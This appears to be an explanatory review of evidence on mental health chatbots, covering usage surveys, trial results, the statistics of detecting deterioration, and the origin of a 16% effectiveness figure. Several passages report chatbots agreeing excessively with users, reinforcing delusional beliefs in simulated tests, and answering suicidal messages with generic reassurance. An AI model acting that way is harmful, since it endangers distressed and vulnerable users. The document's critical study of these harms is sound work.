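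Students with more depressive symptoms opened up emotionally in 99% of their sessions, compared with 84% for the others. Both figures are probably too high for students in general, because the analysis included only those who had opened up at least once. It is more useful to know that use peaked early in the morning and late at night, and that some students liked using the chatbot to reflect between counselling appointments.

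*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review of 21 studies, found that use of purpose-built generative chatbots often declined over time. The reviewers attribute this to limited interactivity and to users losing trust after inaccurate or unsuitable replies.

### ChatGPT and other general assistants

In a survey of 511 psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong, described in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, 66% said they had used a general AI assistant for emotional concerns. In another survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most users found the chatbots helpful and few reported bad experiences. Yet most of the psychology students in that survey would not recommend them for mental health. People who stopped after a bad experience may also be less likely to answer such a survey.

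Controlled evidence is scarce. In the small trial by Kuta and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT did better on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than people who used no chatbot, but not on well-being. A 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI was much larger, with 981 people, but all of them used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned what people talked about and whether they typed or spoke.

According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, those assigned differences had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes and depended on it more. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, because lonely people may have used it more. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than they would be without it.

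The same review describes a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Those with more anxiety and depression later became more dependent on chatbots, but greater dependence did not predict later symptoms. This fits the idea that troubled people seek out chatbots, though two rounds of questionnaires can't rule out effects in both directions.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate counts distressed users, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Even rare failures matter with this many distressed users, because if ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of a million people, that would affect 10,000 of them.

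### How an average can hide people who get worse

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot. Seventy improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9, 20 don't change and 10 get worse by 6 points. The average improvement is (70 × 6 − 10 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3.6 points, the same as if everyone had improved by 3.6. A trial that reports only the average would show the same result in both cases.

Some people get worse whatever they do, so the ten who deteriorated don't prove that the chatbot did harm. Researchers need to compare them with the control group. If ten people also got worse there, the chatbot probably wasn't responsible. If only four did, the chatbot may have harmed some users while helping the average one, though a difference that small could also be chance.

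Detecting harm takes a large trial. The number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If a chatbot doubled the share of people who got worse from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people per group to detect it. Even the Kai trial, with 336 people in its chatbot group, was smaller than that. Small trials can still contribute if they all report the same things, because reviewers can then pool the results:

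- how many people in each group got worse, by an amount set in advance
- adverse events, defined before the trial starts
- crises, including any that the software missed
- how often staff stepped in, and why
- why people stopped using the chatbot

Hull and colleagues report that by week six, five of 218 Ash users (2.3%) had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 and four (1.8%) on the GAD-7. They call this lower than the 12% reported for waitlist groups in therapy trials, but don't say how far a score had to rise to count as deterioration. Another 87 people didn't answer at six weeks. If a third of them had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, the total would be 34 out of 305, or 11%. There is no evidence that so many did, but the missing answers make the 2.3% too uncertain to compare with the waitlist figure.

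### How often studies look for harm

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers the same 21 studies as the review of user experience. Only two, the trials of Therabot and generative Woebot, reported formally monitoring adverse events, and none of the 21 defined the term. Where the other 19 mention no harm, readers can't tell whether none occurred or nobody checked. Some failures still came to light, such as when HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

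In the small Woebot trial, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, checked all 2,207 replies that the generative version wrote over two weeks. None gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Four were undesirable in other ways. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written something in Spanish, and in the fourth the chatbot told a user with a hangover that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

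None of the 81 people who used the generative version had a serious adverse event. When none of n people has one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 3.7%, or one in 27. The trial excluded people who had a suicide plan or had recently attempted suicide. It also didn't measure depression or anxiety, so it can't show whether anyone's symptoms got worse.

Software in both versions checked messages for signs of a risk of harm to the user or others. It flagged at least one message from 20 of 81 people (25%) in the generative group and 13 of 78 (17%) in the scripted group. Campellone and colleagues call the groups consistent, and the difference could be due to chance, but it is worth checking in a larger trial because people may disclose more to a chatbot that answers freely.

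In another pilot of a generative chatbot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. Alerts measure how often a program detects risk, so a low count could mean either that users are safe or that the program misses signs of risk.

Hull and colleagues checked whether Ash's software had missed any crises. The software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and a manual check of 1,200 randomly chosen sessions found no crisis that it had missed. That is reassuring, but the result is still compatible with up to about 17 missed crises across all the sessions.

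They also tested the model 100 times on each of ten scenarios involving problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts, and it responded appropriately 87.7% of the time. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that widely used general models responded inappropriately to about one in five such prompts. Ash may be safer than those models, but about one in eight responses was still inappropriate. Hull and colleagues planned to test whether Ash's safeguards would have blocked these responses, but they give no result.

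### Twenty-two kinds of harm

The harms review by Diel and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, covers 119 papers. News coverage often mentions its list of 22 kinds of harm, including false information, excessive agreement with users, emotional dependence, and sudden loss of support when a service closes. The list comes from only 32 of the papers, all of them conceptual papers that discuss possible harms without measuring them.

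Thirteen of those papers mention privacy, 12 mention false information and nine mention excessive agreement. These numbers reflect how often researchers raise each concern, not how often it affects users. Diel and colleagues say the frequency and effects of most of the harms remain unclear. They also excluded papers about benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

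Another 29 papers studied chatbots for mental health support. In 18 of these, researchers wrote messages from imaginary patients and judged the replies. Such tests can show that a dangerous reply is possible, but not how often real users receive one or what they do next. The tests could overstate harm, because a user might ignore bad advice. They could also miss harm, because they usually start with a fresh conversation, while real users often have long chat histories and replies can get worse as a conversation goes on.

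There is even less evidence about delusions. Seven papers discuss "AI psychosis", the idea that chatbots can trigger or reinforce delusional beliefs, but six of them are conceptual. In the seventh, researchers simulated users whose beliefs became steadily more delusional. The models reinforced these beliefs to varying degrees, and did so more when users hinted at them than when they stated them openly. Lawsuits and news reports describe real people who became delusional or died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These cases justify investigation, but we can't tell from them how common the problem is or what would have happened without the chatbot.

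A trial that ends after eight weeks, while the chatbot is still running, can't detect harm from a later shutdown. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, after the company shut it down. Users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion in another program.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

Articles about therapy chatbots often say that only 16% of the chatbots based on language models have been properly tested for effectiveness. SmarterArticles traces the figure through an April 2026 preprint, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, to a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Torous and colleagues.

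Hua and colleagues sorted 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 into three stages: technical testing, small studies of whether people would use the chatbot, and tests of whether it relieved symptoms. Among the studies of language-model chatbots, 77% were technical tests and 16% tested effects on symptoms. Across all 160 studies, including those of older scripted programs, 47% tested effects on symptoms.

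The 16% is a share of published studies, not of chatbots. The share of chatbots tested for effectiveness is probably lower, because many commercial products never appear in a journal. A chatbot that was tested wasn't necessarily found effective.

A later count had similar results. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, which searched for studies up to July 2025, found 36 in which people used a language-model program for support. Only 12 measured clinical outcomes, and ten had a control group. Half the studies had 42 participants or fewer, and only one recruited people with a diagnosed mental disorder. The Limbic Care, ChatMind and Kai results came out after that search, so both counts are somewhat out of date.
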